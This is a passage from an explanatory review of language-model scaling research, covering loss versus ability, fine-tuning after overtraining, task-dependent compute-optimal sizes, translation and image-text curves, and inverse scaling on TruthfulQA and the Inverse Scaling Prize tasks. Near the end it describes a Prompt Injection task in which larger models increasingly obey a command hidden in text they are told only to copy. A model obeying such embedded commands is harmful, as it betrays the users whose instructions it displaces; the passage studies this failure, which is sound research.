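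The evidence that flatness *causes* the better results is weaker. The proof of the drift assumes stochastic gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW. The researchers proved a link between flatness and usefulness only for a one-layer model of an artificial bracket language. There, the flattest solution counts unmatched brackets, which also solves the new task, while less flat solutions can fit the pretraining task with random features.

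These results contradict the correspondence between loss and ability less than they seem to. Two models that give identical probabilities to every text must behave identically when a user only prompts them. Liu and colleagues found differences in what a probe or further training could extract from models. Their models were also close to the lowest possible loss, which models of real text are not known to have reached.

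### When a lower loss gives worse results after fine-tuning

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to follow instructions. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found cases in which more pretraining improved the pretrained model but made the fine-tuned one worse.

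Researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and chose the best learning rate for each. After fine-tuning on a set of human preferences about chatbot answers, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did worse on several tests of reasoning and knowledge, falling to about the level of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint with more pretraining had scored higher on every test.

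The proposed mechanism is *progressive sensitivity*, meaning that the longer a model has trained, the more a change of a given size damages what it has learned. Suppose further pretraining lowers a model's loss from 3.0 to 2.8 and then to 2.7, while the damage from fine-tuning grows from 0.1 to 0.15 and then to 0.35. The loss after fine-tuning is then 3.10, 2.95 and 3.05. Further pretraining lowers the loss after fine-tuning until the damage grows faster than the pretrained model improves.

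The OLMo checkpoints had stopped at different learning rates, which could have affected the results. To rule this out, the researchers trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text and reduced the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. In these small models, adding random noise of a fixed size to the parameters did more damage after longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Smaller changes to the parameters delayed the decline, but could also prevent the model from learning the new task well.

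Springer and colleagues' noise test measures much the same property as Liu and colleagues' measure of flatness, because small random changes raise the loss roughly in proportion to the curvature. But Liu and colleagues found that models became flatter with more training, while Springer and colleagues found that they became more sensitive to noise. One possible reason for these opposite trends is that models became flatter after the loss had stopped falling, but became more sensitive while it was still falling. The effect may also depend on model size, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo models showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

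Pretraining settings can also matter. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay. Models with a lower pretraining loss usually did better after adaptation to new tasks, but in three of five groups, some models with a lower loss did worse. Fine-tuning can also erase differences. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026), small models with clearly different perplexities had very similar scores after fine-tuning, and their ranking changed.

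Equal loss is therefore a more reliable sign of equal ability in models straight after pretraining than in the products developers make from them. The link between loss and ability can still hold after further training. Shen and colleagues found that pretraining loss closely predicted chess scores after reinforcement learning. But two models with equal loss may not respond equally well to the same fine-tuning.

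### Replacing the average loss

Two models can have the same average loss but differ in how well they predict particular kinds of tokens. Suppose 5% of the tokens in a text require reasoning. One model has a loss of 2.00 on ordinary tokens and 3.00 on reasoning tokens, while another has 2.05 on both. Both average 2.05, but the second model is far better on the tokens that matter for a reasoning test. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model must copy either a long string of zeros or the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings get longer, the model's perplexities on them converge, even though it copies the first correctly and increasingly fails to copy the second.

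#### Measuring the loss on the task

A simple remedy is to measure the *task loss*, the loss on the correct answers to a test. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to the task loss, then used an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from it.

The predictions came from 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which together took 1% of the compute of the two target models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predictions were within about 2 percentage points on four tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, but were off by an average of 6.9 points on four others. For the 7-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge, the method predicted 51.5%, but the true score was 61.9%. The prediction was too low because the method overestimated the task loss and then underestimated the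 accuracy that goes with a given task loss.

Bhagia and colleagues also tried general language-modelling loss as the intermediate step. It worked better than task loss for some tests, but worse for MMLU and HellaSwag. An intermediate step does not always help, since Krajewski and colleagues got smaller errors without one.

Task loss is also a more consistent guide to accuracy than training loss when the training data change. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the relationship between task loss and the share of wrong answers was roughly the same for all six training collections, whereas the relationship between training loss and that share differed for each. This suggests that the training text affects accuracy mainly by changing the probability of the correct answers. However, their models shared an architecture and tokeniser, and the pattern was less clear at high losses.

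#### Giving tokens different weights

Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, kept the loss on general examples but gave each token its own weight. A model's capability score is:

S = −(1/n) Σ wᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, wᵢ is that token's weight, and n is the number of characters in the text. The predicted test score is an S-shaped function of S. The researchers trained a small scoring layer on top of a fixed language model to choose the weights that best predicted the scores of existing models. The 550 examples came from the benchmarks and some worked solutions.

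They used smaller models to choose the weights and mostly larger ones to test them. Converting their squared errors into typical errors in percentage points gives:

| Test | Weighted loss | Average loss | Loss on the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |

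Weighting helped greatly on every test here except HellaSwag, where the plain average was slightly better. For reasoning tasks, the largest weights often fell on tokens that a model could predict only by combining earlier information. The weights were fitted to benchmark scores, so they may also capture features of the models or tests that have little to do with ability. Many of the models used for testing also belonged to families whose smaller models were used to fit the weights.

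The loss on correct answers did worst, which seems to contradict Brandfonbrener and colleagues. But the models Ge and colleagues studied came from many developers and differed in data, tokenisers and fine-tuning. Ge and colleagues suspect that differences in pretraining data distort the probability of the exact answer.

#### Keeping the loss on every token

Hu and colleagues avoided choosing weights by using a neural network that predicts accuracy from a model's probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens and its test scores during the first fifth of training. They also built one version that received only average probabilities and another that received no loss information.

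About 90% of the improvement over the usual S-curves came from the flexible network and the early test scores. The individual token losses contributed only 10%, or roughly 0.16 percentage points of accuracy. Adding average probabilities to the early test scores gave no improvement. The S-curves, which use average loss, had about four times as much error on Pythia and on a partly non-transformer model as on new runs of familiar models, even with the true average loss as input. Pythia and the partly non-transformer model differed from the familiar ones in training data as well as in size and architecture, so one would expect a larger error if the condition for the correspondence between loss and ability fails.

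Average loss therefore leaves out information that matters for ability, but how much it leaves out depends on which models are compared. Models trained on the same text tend to improve on the same tokens as their average loss falls, so the average can be used in place of the losses on individual tokens. Model families trained on different text can have the same average loss but differ greatly on the tokens that matter for a test, and weighting brought the largest gains in these comparisons.

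## Whether the curve depends on the task measured

Roberts and colleagues studied whether the best way to divide compute between parameters and training text depends on the task. They gave the same models two different tests to isolate the effect of the task.

### Curves of equal compute

To draw a curve of equal compute, researchers fix a budget C and train models of several sizes, giving each as much text as the budget allows: D = C/(6N). They then plot the loss against model size. The curve is U-shaped because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, a model that is too small underfits and one that is too large sees too little text. Roberts and colleagues fitted a parabola to each curve:

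L = a + b·log N + c·(log N)²

Its lowest point is at log N = −b/(2c), which gives the compute-optimal size for that budget. Here is an invented example with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss on quiz answers | Loss on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 20 billion | 3.20 | 1.54 |
| 100 million | 10 billion | 3.05 | 1.50 |
| 200 million | 5 billion | 3.00 | 1.54 |
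| 400 million | 2.5 billion | 3.05 | 1.66 |

Loss is lowest at 200 million parameters for the quiz and at 100 million for code. The quiz has a higher loss at every size, but that doesn't affect which size is best for it.

### Knowledge questions and code

Roberts and colleagues trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. About 58% of the training text came from documents rich in facts and 20% was code. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers in 19 datasets, of which nine tested knowledge and ten tested code. The knowledge datasets included TriviaQA and SQuAD. They removed SQuAD's reading passages so that the models had to recall the answers.

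To avoid finding a pattern by chance, the researchers formed their conclusions on nine "hypothesis" datasets and checked them on ten "held-out" ones. The check was not fully independent, because some held-out datasets were other parts of the same benchmarks as the hypothesis datasets.

The best model size was larger than the reference for every knowledge dataset and smaller for every code dataset. The reference sizes were the best sizes that the developers of Llama 3 had estimated from validation loss. They came from another project with its own validation text, so it is uncertain how either skill compares with them. This uncertainty does not affect the gap between knowledge and code, because the same models were tested on both.

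Knowledge questions favored larger models most strongly at small budgets. If two tasks differed only in the coefficients of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the ratio of their best model sizes would be the same at every budget. The gap narrowed as budgets grew, which suggests that the exponents differ too, although Roberts and colleagues found that a formula of this type fitted their test scores poorly. For SWE-bench, one of the code datasets, the best sizes at the lowest budgets were smaller than any model trained, so the researchers left it out of the averages.

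### Changing the data mix

The training text contained about three times as much knowledge as code, which might have caused the difference. To check, Roberts and colleagues trained more models at the smallest budget, 16 for each new mix. They varied the share of code from 11% to 84% and the share of knowledge from 22% to 85%.

Training on more text relevant to a skill lowered the loss on tests of that skill. Adding code lowered the loss on the code tests by more than moving up to the next compute budget with the original mix did. Adding code also raised the best model size for code. The same happened with knowledge, though less clearly.

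Hoffmann and colleagues' formula suggests why the best size rises. Suppose that only a share s of the training text helps with a task, so the data term becomes B/(sD)^β. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when:

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)·(sC/6)^β, so N ∝ s^(β/(α+β))

With the corrected exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, doubling the share of training text relevant to the task raises the best model size by about 43%. Less text is then needed to provide enough relevant examples, so more of the compute budget can go to parameters. This calculation assumes that the rest of the text doesn't help with the task.

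The mix therefore explains part of the difference, but apparently not all of it. When Roberts and colleagues compared knowledge and code at equal shares of relevant text, knowledge still had the larger best model size, which also rose faster as the share increased. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code and so take up more parameters. The gap was wider when they counted only tests in Python.

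However, their labels are rough. Facts also appear in documents they did not label as rich in knowledge, which would raise the best size for knowledge questions and could account for some of the remaining gap. They also ran these experiments at only one budget.

### Changing the validation text

Developers usually choose a model's size by its loss on validation text, so Roberts and colleagues tested how much the choice of text matters. They took samples from FineWeb (general web pages), FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) and The Stack (code).

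| Compute budget | Data mix | Difference in best size between validation texts |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | Some mixes with much more knowledge than code | Almost 50% |
| Smallest | Original | More than 30% |
| Each of the three largest | Original | More than 10% |

The paper's introduction attributes the 50% difference to the data mix, but in the results the difference is between validation texts, and it reaches 50% only with certain mixes.

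None of the validation texts represented both knowledge and code. As the share of code in the training data rose, loss rose on both FineWeb collections and fell on The Stack. A developer who used only one of these texts to choose a model size would in effect be choosing it for only one of the two skills.

Choosing the wrong model size does little harm because the curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. With the corrected exponents, a model 50% larger than the best size has about 1% higher reducible pretraining loss, which would take about 6% more compute to make up. A 10% error in size would take well under 1% more compute.

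### Later evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found a similar split in a different kind of model, the mixture of experts. These models contain many parallel blocks, or experts, but send each token through only a few of them, so developers can add parameters without adding compute per token. The researchers trained all their models on the same 125 billion tokens and varied the number of experts per layer from 8 to 256.

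Adding experts lowered the pretraining loss and the loss on answers to TriviaQA and HellaSwag. On two sets of mathematical word problems, GSM8K and GSM-Plus, the loss on the answers fell at first and then rose. Performance on these problems peaked at about 20 tokens per parameter, counting the parameters in all the experts.

In Roberts and colleagues' experiments, larger models always saw less text, but here the amount of text was constant, so the extra parameters themselves had different effects on the two kinds of task. Reinforcement learning after pretraining did not remove the difference. The results also show that pretraining loss does not fully predict ability, because among models with equal loss, those that used more parameters per token did better on the word problems.

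Published models give weaker support. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, analysed hundreds of models on twelve benchmarks. They estimated how strongly each skill rises with the logarithms of model size and training tokens:

| Benchmark | Effect of model size | Effect of training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.43 ± 0.05 | 0.77 ± 0.09 |
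| HellaSwag | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 0.38 ± 0.08 |
| BBH | 0.66 ± 0.11 | 0.45 ± 0.15 |

Mathematics benefited more from training text, and HellaSwag benefited more from parameters. BBH tests reasoning but also benefited more from parameters, which does not fit a simple rule that reasoning depends on data and knowledge depends on parameters. However, the difference between the effects of text and parameters on BBH is hardly larger than the uncertainty.

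Cai and colleagues also calculated the best model sizes, but most of these lie at the limits they imposed. For mathematics, with a budget of 4 × 10²¹ operations, they recommend a model with 70 million parameters trained on 9.5 trillion tokens. Only the direction of such results is informative. In addition, models in one family are often trained on the same amount of text, so the estimated effect of token count comes largely from comparing families, which also differ in data quality.

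#### Models trained on code

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on code alone and used the fitted curve to predict the best ratio of tokens to parameters. At 5.36 × 10²¹ operations, they predicted a ratio of about 150, far above the usual 20 for ordinary text. They then trained one model at each of three ratios, and the loss was 0.257 at 20 tokens per parameter, 0.254 at 150 and 0.259 at 424.

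This is consistent with Roberts and colleagues' claim that code needs more text per parameter. However, the loss was only 1.2% lower at a ratio of 150 than at 20, and the three runs cannot locate the best ratio precisely. The comparison with ordinary text also changes both the training data and the target, so it cannot separate their effects.

Scaling curves also differ between programming languages. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, a separate paper despite the shared title, fitted a scaling law to each of seven languages, using 420 models. Python had the largest exponents, and Rust's were notably smaller. Python also had the highest irreducible loss, which may partly explain its larger fitted exponents. The researchers tested each model on the language it had learned from, so the training data and the test target again changed together.

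They separated the two in a further experiment that kept the test language fixed. Models trained for two passes over 64 billion tokens of Java had a loss of 0.903 on Java. Replacing the second pass with C#, a similar language, lowered the loss to 0.718. For Python, replacing the second pass with another language usually raised the loss slightly.

The form of the data can matter even when its content stays the same. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on different notations for molecules and reports that the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the notation.

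The best training text also depends on the target tasks and the amount of compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. Models trained on the selected text needed about half as much compute to match those trained on a strong existing dataset, but selecting for the standard benchmarks weakened the models' broader abilities. Small models did best with strict selection, and larger ones did best with more varied text. The best share of the text to keep was 3% at 10²⁰ operations and 30% at 10²³.

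### Translation

The tests in the studies above cover different subjects, but translation tests can produce different slopes even when they cover the same subject. Each test item pairs an English sentence with a German one, and usually one is a translation of the other. For a model that translates from English into German, a *source-original* test pairs original English with translated German, and a *target-original* test pairs original German with translated English.

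Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, compared source-original and target-original tests using models of about 100 million to 3.5 billion parameters. Starting from a medium-sized model, a 2.5-fold increase in size brought the reducible loss below 0.05 on every source-original test. They estimated that the target-original tests would require an 11-fold increase. In source-original tests, the model predicts translated text, which tends to be simpler and less varied than natural text, so even a fairly small model can predict it almost as well as possible.

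These factors depend on the starting loss as well as the slope. If the reducible loss started at 0.10 on both kinds of test, the factors would correspond to exponents of 0.76 and 0.29. The fitted exponents also differed clearly and were generally larger on source-original tests.

Ghorbani and colleagues contrast this with the results of Kaplan and colleagues, whose curves for different texts were almost parallel. The two findings are compatible because Kaplan and colleagues used books, Wikipedia and web pages, which are all mostly natural writing, and compared total losses without subtracting an irreducible part.

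#### Lower loss but worse translations

Ghorbani and colleagues also scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. On target-original tests, BLEU improved as the loss fell. On source-original tests, the loss kept falling as models grew, but beyond a certain point BLEU got worse. BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, showed the same pattern.

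Cross-entropy and BLEU can disagree because cross-entropy measures how well the model predicts each word of the reference translation given the correct earlier words. BLEU scores a translation the model produces itself, so it also depends on how the model chooses among possible words. Ghorbani and colleagues tuned the settings for that choice on one medium-sized model and used them for all the others, which might have put larger models at a disadvantage.

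Changing the training data also changed the curves. In another experiment, the researchers had a model with 380 million parameters translate natural German text into English, then trained new models to translate the English back into German. Larger models had a lower loss on this training data, but their loss on all the usual tests began to rise beyond about 400 million parameters. The researchers suspect that the limit reflects the size of the model that made the translations, but they did not test this.

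#### The language of the pretraining text

Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, kept the model at 3 billion parameters and varied the amount and language of its pretraining text. They then fine-tuned the model for translation. After pretraining on equal amounts of English and French, scores for translation from English into French rose steadily with more pretraining. The BLEU score followed a formula in which Dₚ is the amount of pretraining text and A, α and β are fitted constants:

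BLEU = (log(A·Dₚ^α))^β

For models pretrained on English alone and fine-tuned on a fairly small translation dataset, BLEU fluctuated and sometimes fell as the amount of pretraining text grew, while cross-entropy on the translation task kept improving. When the fine-tuning set had 21 billion tokens, pretraining hardly affected BLEU.

Isik and colleagues attribute the decline to a poor match between the pretraining text and the task. They measure the match by the shares of the two languages in the pretraining text:

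match = P₁P₂ + 0.7P₁ + 0.8P₂

P₁ is the source language's share of the mixture, and P₂ is the target language's share. An even mixture of English and French scores 1 for English-to-French translation, and English alone scores 0.7.

This measure does not predict when the decline occurs. Pretraining on English alone also scores 0.7 for translation into German and Romanian, but BLEU rose steadily in both cases. Pretraining on French alone scores 0 for translation into German, and BLEU still rose steadily. The experiments show that the pretraining text can change the shape of a quality curve while the cross-entropy curve keeps its usual form, but they do not explain why English-to-French translation was affected.

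### When neither dataset scales better on every task

In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained models to match images with text, using LAION, a public collection of captioned images. They compared these with OpenAI's CLIP models, which had learned from a private collection. Both series used the same architectures and a contrastive loss, which rewards a model for matching each image with its own caption and not with others.

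The researchers fitted the error rate as a power law in compute. For each exponent, the table shows the share of the error that remains after a tenfold increase in compute.

| Test | OpenAI's data | LAION |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 69% | 78% |
| Classifying altered or unusual images | 58% | 74% |
| Matching images and captions, MS-COCO | 89% | 83% |
| Matching images and captions, Flickr30K | 79% | 65% |

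The models trained on OpenAI's data improved faster at classification, and those trained on LAION improved faster at matching images with captions. A general advantage, such as better tuning, would probably have made one series steeper on all four tests. The reversal therefore suggests that the training data caused the difference, and Cherti and colleagues explain it the same way. They suggest that OpenAI may have chosen images that suited ImageNet. LAION's creators had used an existing CLIP model to keep images that closely matched their captions, which may have suited the retrieval tests.

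The evidence for this explanation is indirect. OpenAI's series had only three models, and the fits had no irreducible term. LAION's curve combined training sets of different sizes. Batch sizes differed between the series, but in control experiments this changed scores by only 0.2 to 0.5%. Cherti and colleagues propose testing their explanation by filtering the data in different ways and measuring the slopes again.

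### Separating the target, the data and the loss function

A model family's scaling curve and best size depend on the *target*, so no single curve or size applies to everything the family can do. The training data may also matter, since a task may need more parameters either because of something about the task itself or because the training text contains many examples of it. In the skill model, both factors also affect the slope.

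Roberts and colleagues' data mixes show that changing the data can change the best model size even when the tests stay the same. The image-text results suggest that the effects of data and target also interact. If so, whether a dataset scales well depends on the test.

Each of these comparisons kept the loss function fixed, so none of them measures its effect. Models trained with the same loss function had different slopes on different tests, so the loss function alone does not determine the slope on every task. A different loss function might still change those slopes, perhaps more on some tasks than on others.

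## What it shows when results get worse with scale

On some tests, larger models score worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. Because larger models have a lower training loss, this pattern has led to bold claims that the training objective rewards something other than good answers.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes two reasons a model may give a false answer. The model may have learned its training text badly, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643. Or it may have learned the text well, since people often write things that are untrue. The paper calls a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it is likely in the training text. Scaling up should make mistakes like the multiplication error rarer and imitative falsehoods more common.

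Here is an invented example. Of the training passages that answer a certain question, 70% repeat a myth and 30% state the fact.

| Answer | Share of training passages | Small model's probability | Large model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myth | 70% | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Fact | 30% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Something irrelevant | 0% | 0.50 | 0.07 |

With the larger model, the average loss on these answers falls from 1.33 to 0.68 nats, while the chance of a false answer rises from 30% to 65%. If 70% of the passages had stated the fact, the same loss function would have made the larger model more truthful. Even if Lin and colleagues are right, the falsehoods come from the data together with a loss function that rewards matching the data.

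### The TruthfulQA results

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. TruthfulQA therefore also rates whether each answer is informative. The table gives percentages for GPT-3 and for GPT-Neo/J, a series of similar models trained on different text.

| Series | Parameters | True | Informative | Both |
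|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125 million | 43.6 | 54.3 | 10.3 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 1.3 billion | 37.9 | 74.5 | 16.2 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 2.7 billion | 40.0 | 78.9 | 21.9 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 6 billion | 26.8 | 90.0 | 18.2 |

A person with internet access answered a sample of the questions, and 94% of the answers were true and 87% were both true and informative.

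Much of the decline comes from the metric, which counts true answers even when they are uninformative. The smallest GPT-3 model gave true but uninformative answers to 22.8% of the questions, and the largest to 2.2%. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly. About a fifth of informative answers were true at either size, so larger models gave more false answers mainly because they gave informative answers more often.

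A multiple-choice version scores models by how much probability they give to the true options, so evasion cannot explain its results. The largest GPT-Neo/J model still scored 12% lower than the smallest, and no model did significantly better than guessing.

The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions also exaggerated the trend. They tested some questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without this check. On a truth scale from 0 to 1, the average GPT-3 score fell from 0.330 at the smallest size to 0.209 at the largest across all the questions, and from 0.378 to 0.284 on the unchecked ones. The decline also appears without the selection, although the largest model did slightly better than the next largest on the unchecked questions.

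#### Control questions

Lin and colleagues tested whether the models were failing for lack of skill by changing one to three words in each question so that it no longer invited a misconception. When asked about the function of a monkey's paw, the largest GPT-3 model answered that it was a talisman that grants wishes, but when asked about a monkey's tail, it correctly mentioned balance. Truthfulness on these control questions rose with size in every model family. When the researchers paraphrased the original questions, the largest models still did worse than the smaller ones.

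These results make it unlikely that odd wording caused the failures. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they are less able to rule out weaknesses related to a question's meaning. For example, many readers would take a question about a monkey's paw to refer to the well-known horror story.

The prompt affected truthfulness more than model size did. The largest GPT-3 model gave true answers 58% of the time with a prompt to avoid common myths and decline to answer unless certain, but only 12.5% of the time with a prompt containing answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist. That gap is almost three times the decline in truthfulness between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models. As before, most of the improvement came from declining to answer, since only 21% of the answers with the careful prompt were both true and informative.

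Some later models did improve with size on the multiple-choice version, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human preferences, and Gopher, a DeepMind model trained on more carefully filtered text. Anthropic's models also improved at the largest sizes after being trained to respond as if every conversation began with a prompt asking for helpful and honest answers. Without this extra training, they showed the same decline as GPT-3. Anthropic's comparison is better evidence about the objective than the original curves because it used the same pretrained models and changed only the later training.

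### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In 2022, researchers announced the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered $250,000 in prizes for finding more such tasks. They argued that inverse scaling on a task people care about is evidence that the language-modelling objective is misaligned with human preferences, because doing better on the objective leads to worse behaviour. They also mentioned flawed training data as a possible cause.

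*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a contest that drew 99 submissions, 11 of which won third prizes. The organisers awarded no higher prizes, partly because many of the tasks did not show convincingly that the failure would matter in practice. They tested the submissions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that spanned five orders of magnitude in training compute. Some of these models were private, so contestants could not have tailored their tasks to them.

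| Task | What the model has to do | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes | Strong prior |
| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | Strong prior |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Strong prior |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence without obeying a command in it | Strong prior |
| Modus Tollens | Infer "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q" | Unwanted imitation |
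| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Distractor task |
| NeQA | Answer questions containing "not" | Distractor task |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Distractor task |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds new information | Distractor task |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its result | Misleading examples |
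| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples with repeated answers | Misleading examples |

A strong prior means that text memorised in training outweighs the instructions in the prompt. Lin and colleagues explained falsehoods as unwanted imitation. A distractor task is an easier, similar task that a model may do instead of the real one. In the last two tasks, the prompt contains correct examples that happen to suggest a wrong rule.

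#### How one task works

In Hindsight Neglect, the prompt contains ten bets, each labeled as the right or wrong decision, followed by a question about one more. The table shows two of the ten and a final question, along with each bet's expected value.

| | Possible results | Expected value | Actual result | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 91% chance of losing $900, 9% of winning $5 | −$818.55 | Lost $900 | No |
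| Example | 30% chance of losing $5, 70% of winning $250 | +$173.50 | Won $250 | Yes |
| Final question | 94% chance of losing $50, 6% of winning $5 | −$46.70 | Won $5 | No |

In all ten examples, the bets with a positive expected value won and the others lost. A model could therefore get every example right just by checking whether the person won. Only the final question distinguishes that rule from the correct one.

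The smallest models answered roughly at random. At around 10²² operations of training compute, scores fell below chance, which suggests that the models had started to follow the wrong rule. They did so because they had become better at finding patterns in a prompt.

### Trends that reversed

Researchers at Google then tested the prize tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters and five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Six of the eleven tasks showed U-shaped scaling, in which scores fell and then rose at the largest sizes. One task improved throughout, and four still showed inverse scaling.

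An earlier version of the study covered the four winning tasks from the contest's first round and reported U-shaped curves for three. One of the organisers objected that the researchers had changed the prompts. For some tasks they had added a worked example where the contest gave none, and for another they had removed some of the misleading examples that made it difficult. In a revised version, two tasks had U-shaped curves and the other two still showed inverse scaling. The organiser accepted the new set-up and found even this result somewhat surprising, because the declines had been so consistent across other model families.

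A "U-shaped" curve can show only a partial recovery. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six tasks (Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA), the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. GPT-4 scored well on four of the six tasks for which they report its results, including a perfect score on Hindsight Neglect, but it did worse than chance on Memo Trap. These models date from 2022 and 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so their failures are little evidence of whether a current model would fail the same tasks.

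#### Why a score can fall while every skill improves

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, suggest that NeQA requires two skills, answering the question and understanding the negation. Suppose each question has two options. Let a be the chance that the model picks the right answer to the question without "not", and q the chance that it takes the "not" into account. If the two are independent:

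accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

| Model | Knows the answer, a | Notices "not", q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

On questions that contain a negation, scores can fall with scale even when neither the model's knowledge nor its understanding of negation declines, because a model that knows the answer but misses the "not" is reliably wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the same task can show inverse, U-shaped or positive scaling, and that the trend shifts in that order as the prompting method or model family becomes more powerful.

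These reversals make inverse scaling weaker evidence of a misaligned objective. PaLM models of every size learned to predict the next token. If that objective rewarded ignoring "not", a larger model should have ignored it more. One critic of the contest concluded that the four first-round tasks revealed gaps in ability that more scale would close, not a problem with the training objective.

The organiser replied that a model may understand negation but fail to use that understanding. The PaLM results give this some support. Without any further training, a single worked example turned many of the declines into U-shaped curves, and on several tasks scores rose steadily with size when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

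The Prompt Injection task tells models to copy a sentence and ignore any command hidden in it. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute and then got worse. The smallest models could not copy sentences reliably. Somewhat larger ones could, but still larger ones increasingly followed the hidden command.

### Declines during training

Larger models usually fit their training text better, so worse results at larger sizes could come from the extra parameters or the better fit. Michaelov and Bergen (2023) separated the two in *Emergent Inabilities?* by following models of fixed size through training. They tested the eight Pythia models at eight points between 4 and 300 billion training tokens, on ten of the prize tasks and two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA.

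For each task, they fitted accuracy to the logarithms of the parameter count and the number of training tokens, and to the interaction between the two. The table gives t-values, which are the estimated effects divided by their uncertainty. Negative values mean lower accuracy, and values above about 2 or below about -2 are unlikely to arise by chance. A negative interaction means that accuracy falls faster during training in larger models.

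| Task | Parameters | Training tokens | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, one true option | −10.9 | −11.5 | −3.0 |
| TruthfulQA, several true options | −24.7 | −23.9 | −12.0 |
| Memo Trap | −10.1 | −11.3 | −9.7 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | −3.2 | −9.6 | −6.4 |
| Hindsight Neglect | −4.2 | −4.7 | −2.9 |
| Resisting Correction | 5.1 | 5.6 | −1.9 |

Performance clearly declined during training on the first five tasks. On three others, including Resisting Correction, only the largest one or two models seemed to get worse. The remaining four showed no clear pattern. The t-values probably overstate the certainty, because the 64 measurements for each task come from only eight training runs, and neighbouring checkpoints of one run tend to be alike.

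Extra parameters cannot explain a decline in a model whose size stays the same. On these five tasks, adding parameters and adding text had the same effect, as one would expect if ability depends on how well a model has learned its training text. But every checkpoint was trained with the same objective, so the experiment cannot show whether a different objective would have prevented the decline.

McKenzie and colleagues also tracked Anthropic's models during training and found a wider variety of curves. Scores on Hindsight Neglect, NeQA and Pattern Match Suppression fell as training progressed at every model size. On Resisting Correction, the largest model's score changed direction more than once in a single run, so a decline between two checkpoints is not a reliable way to predict the effect of further training.

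### Loss function, data or prompt

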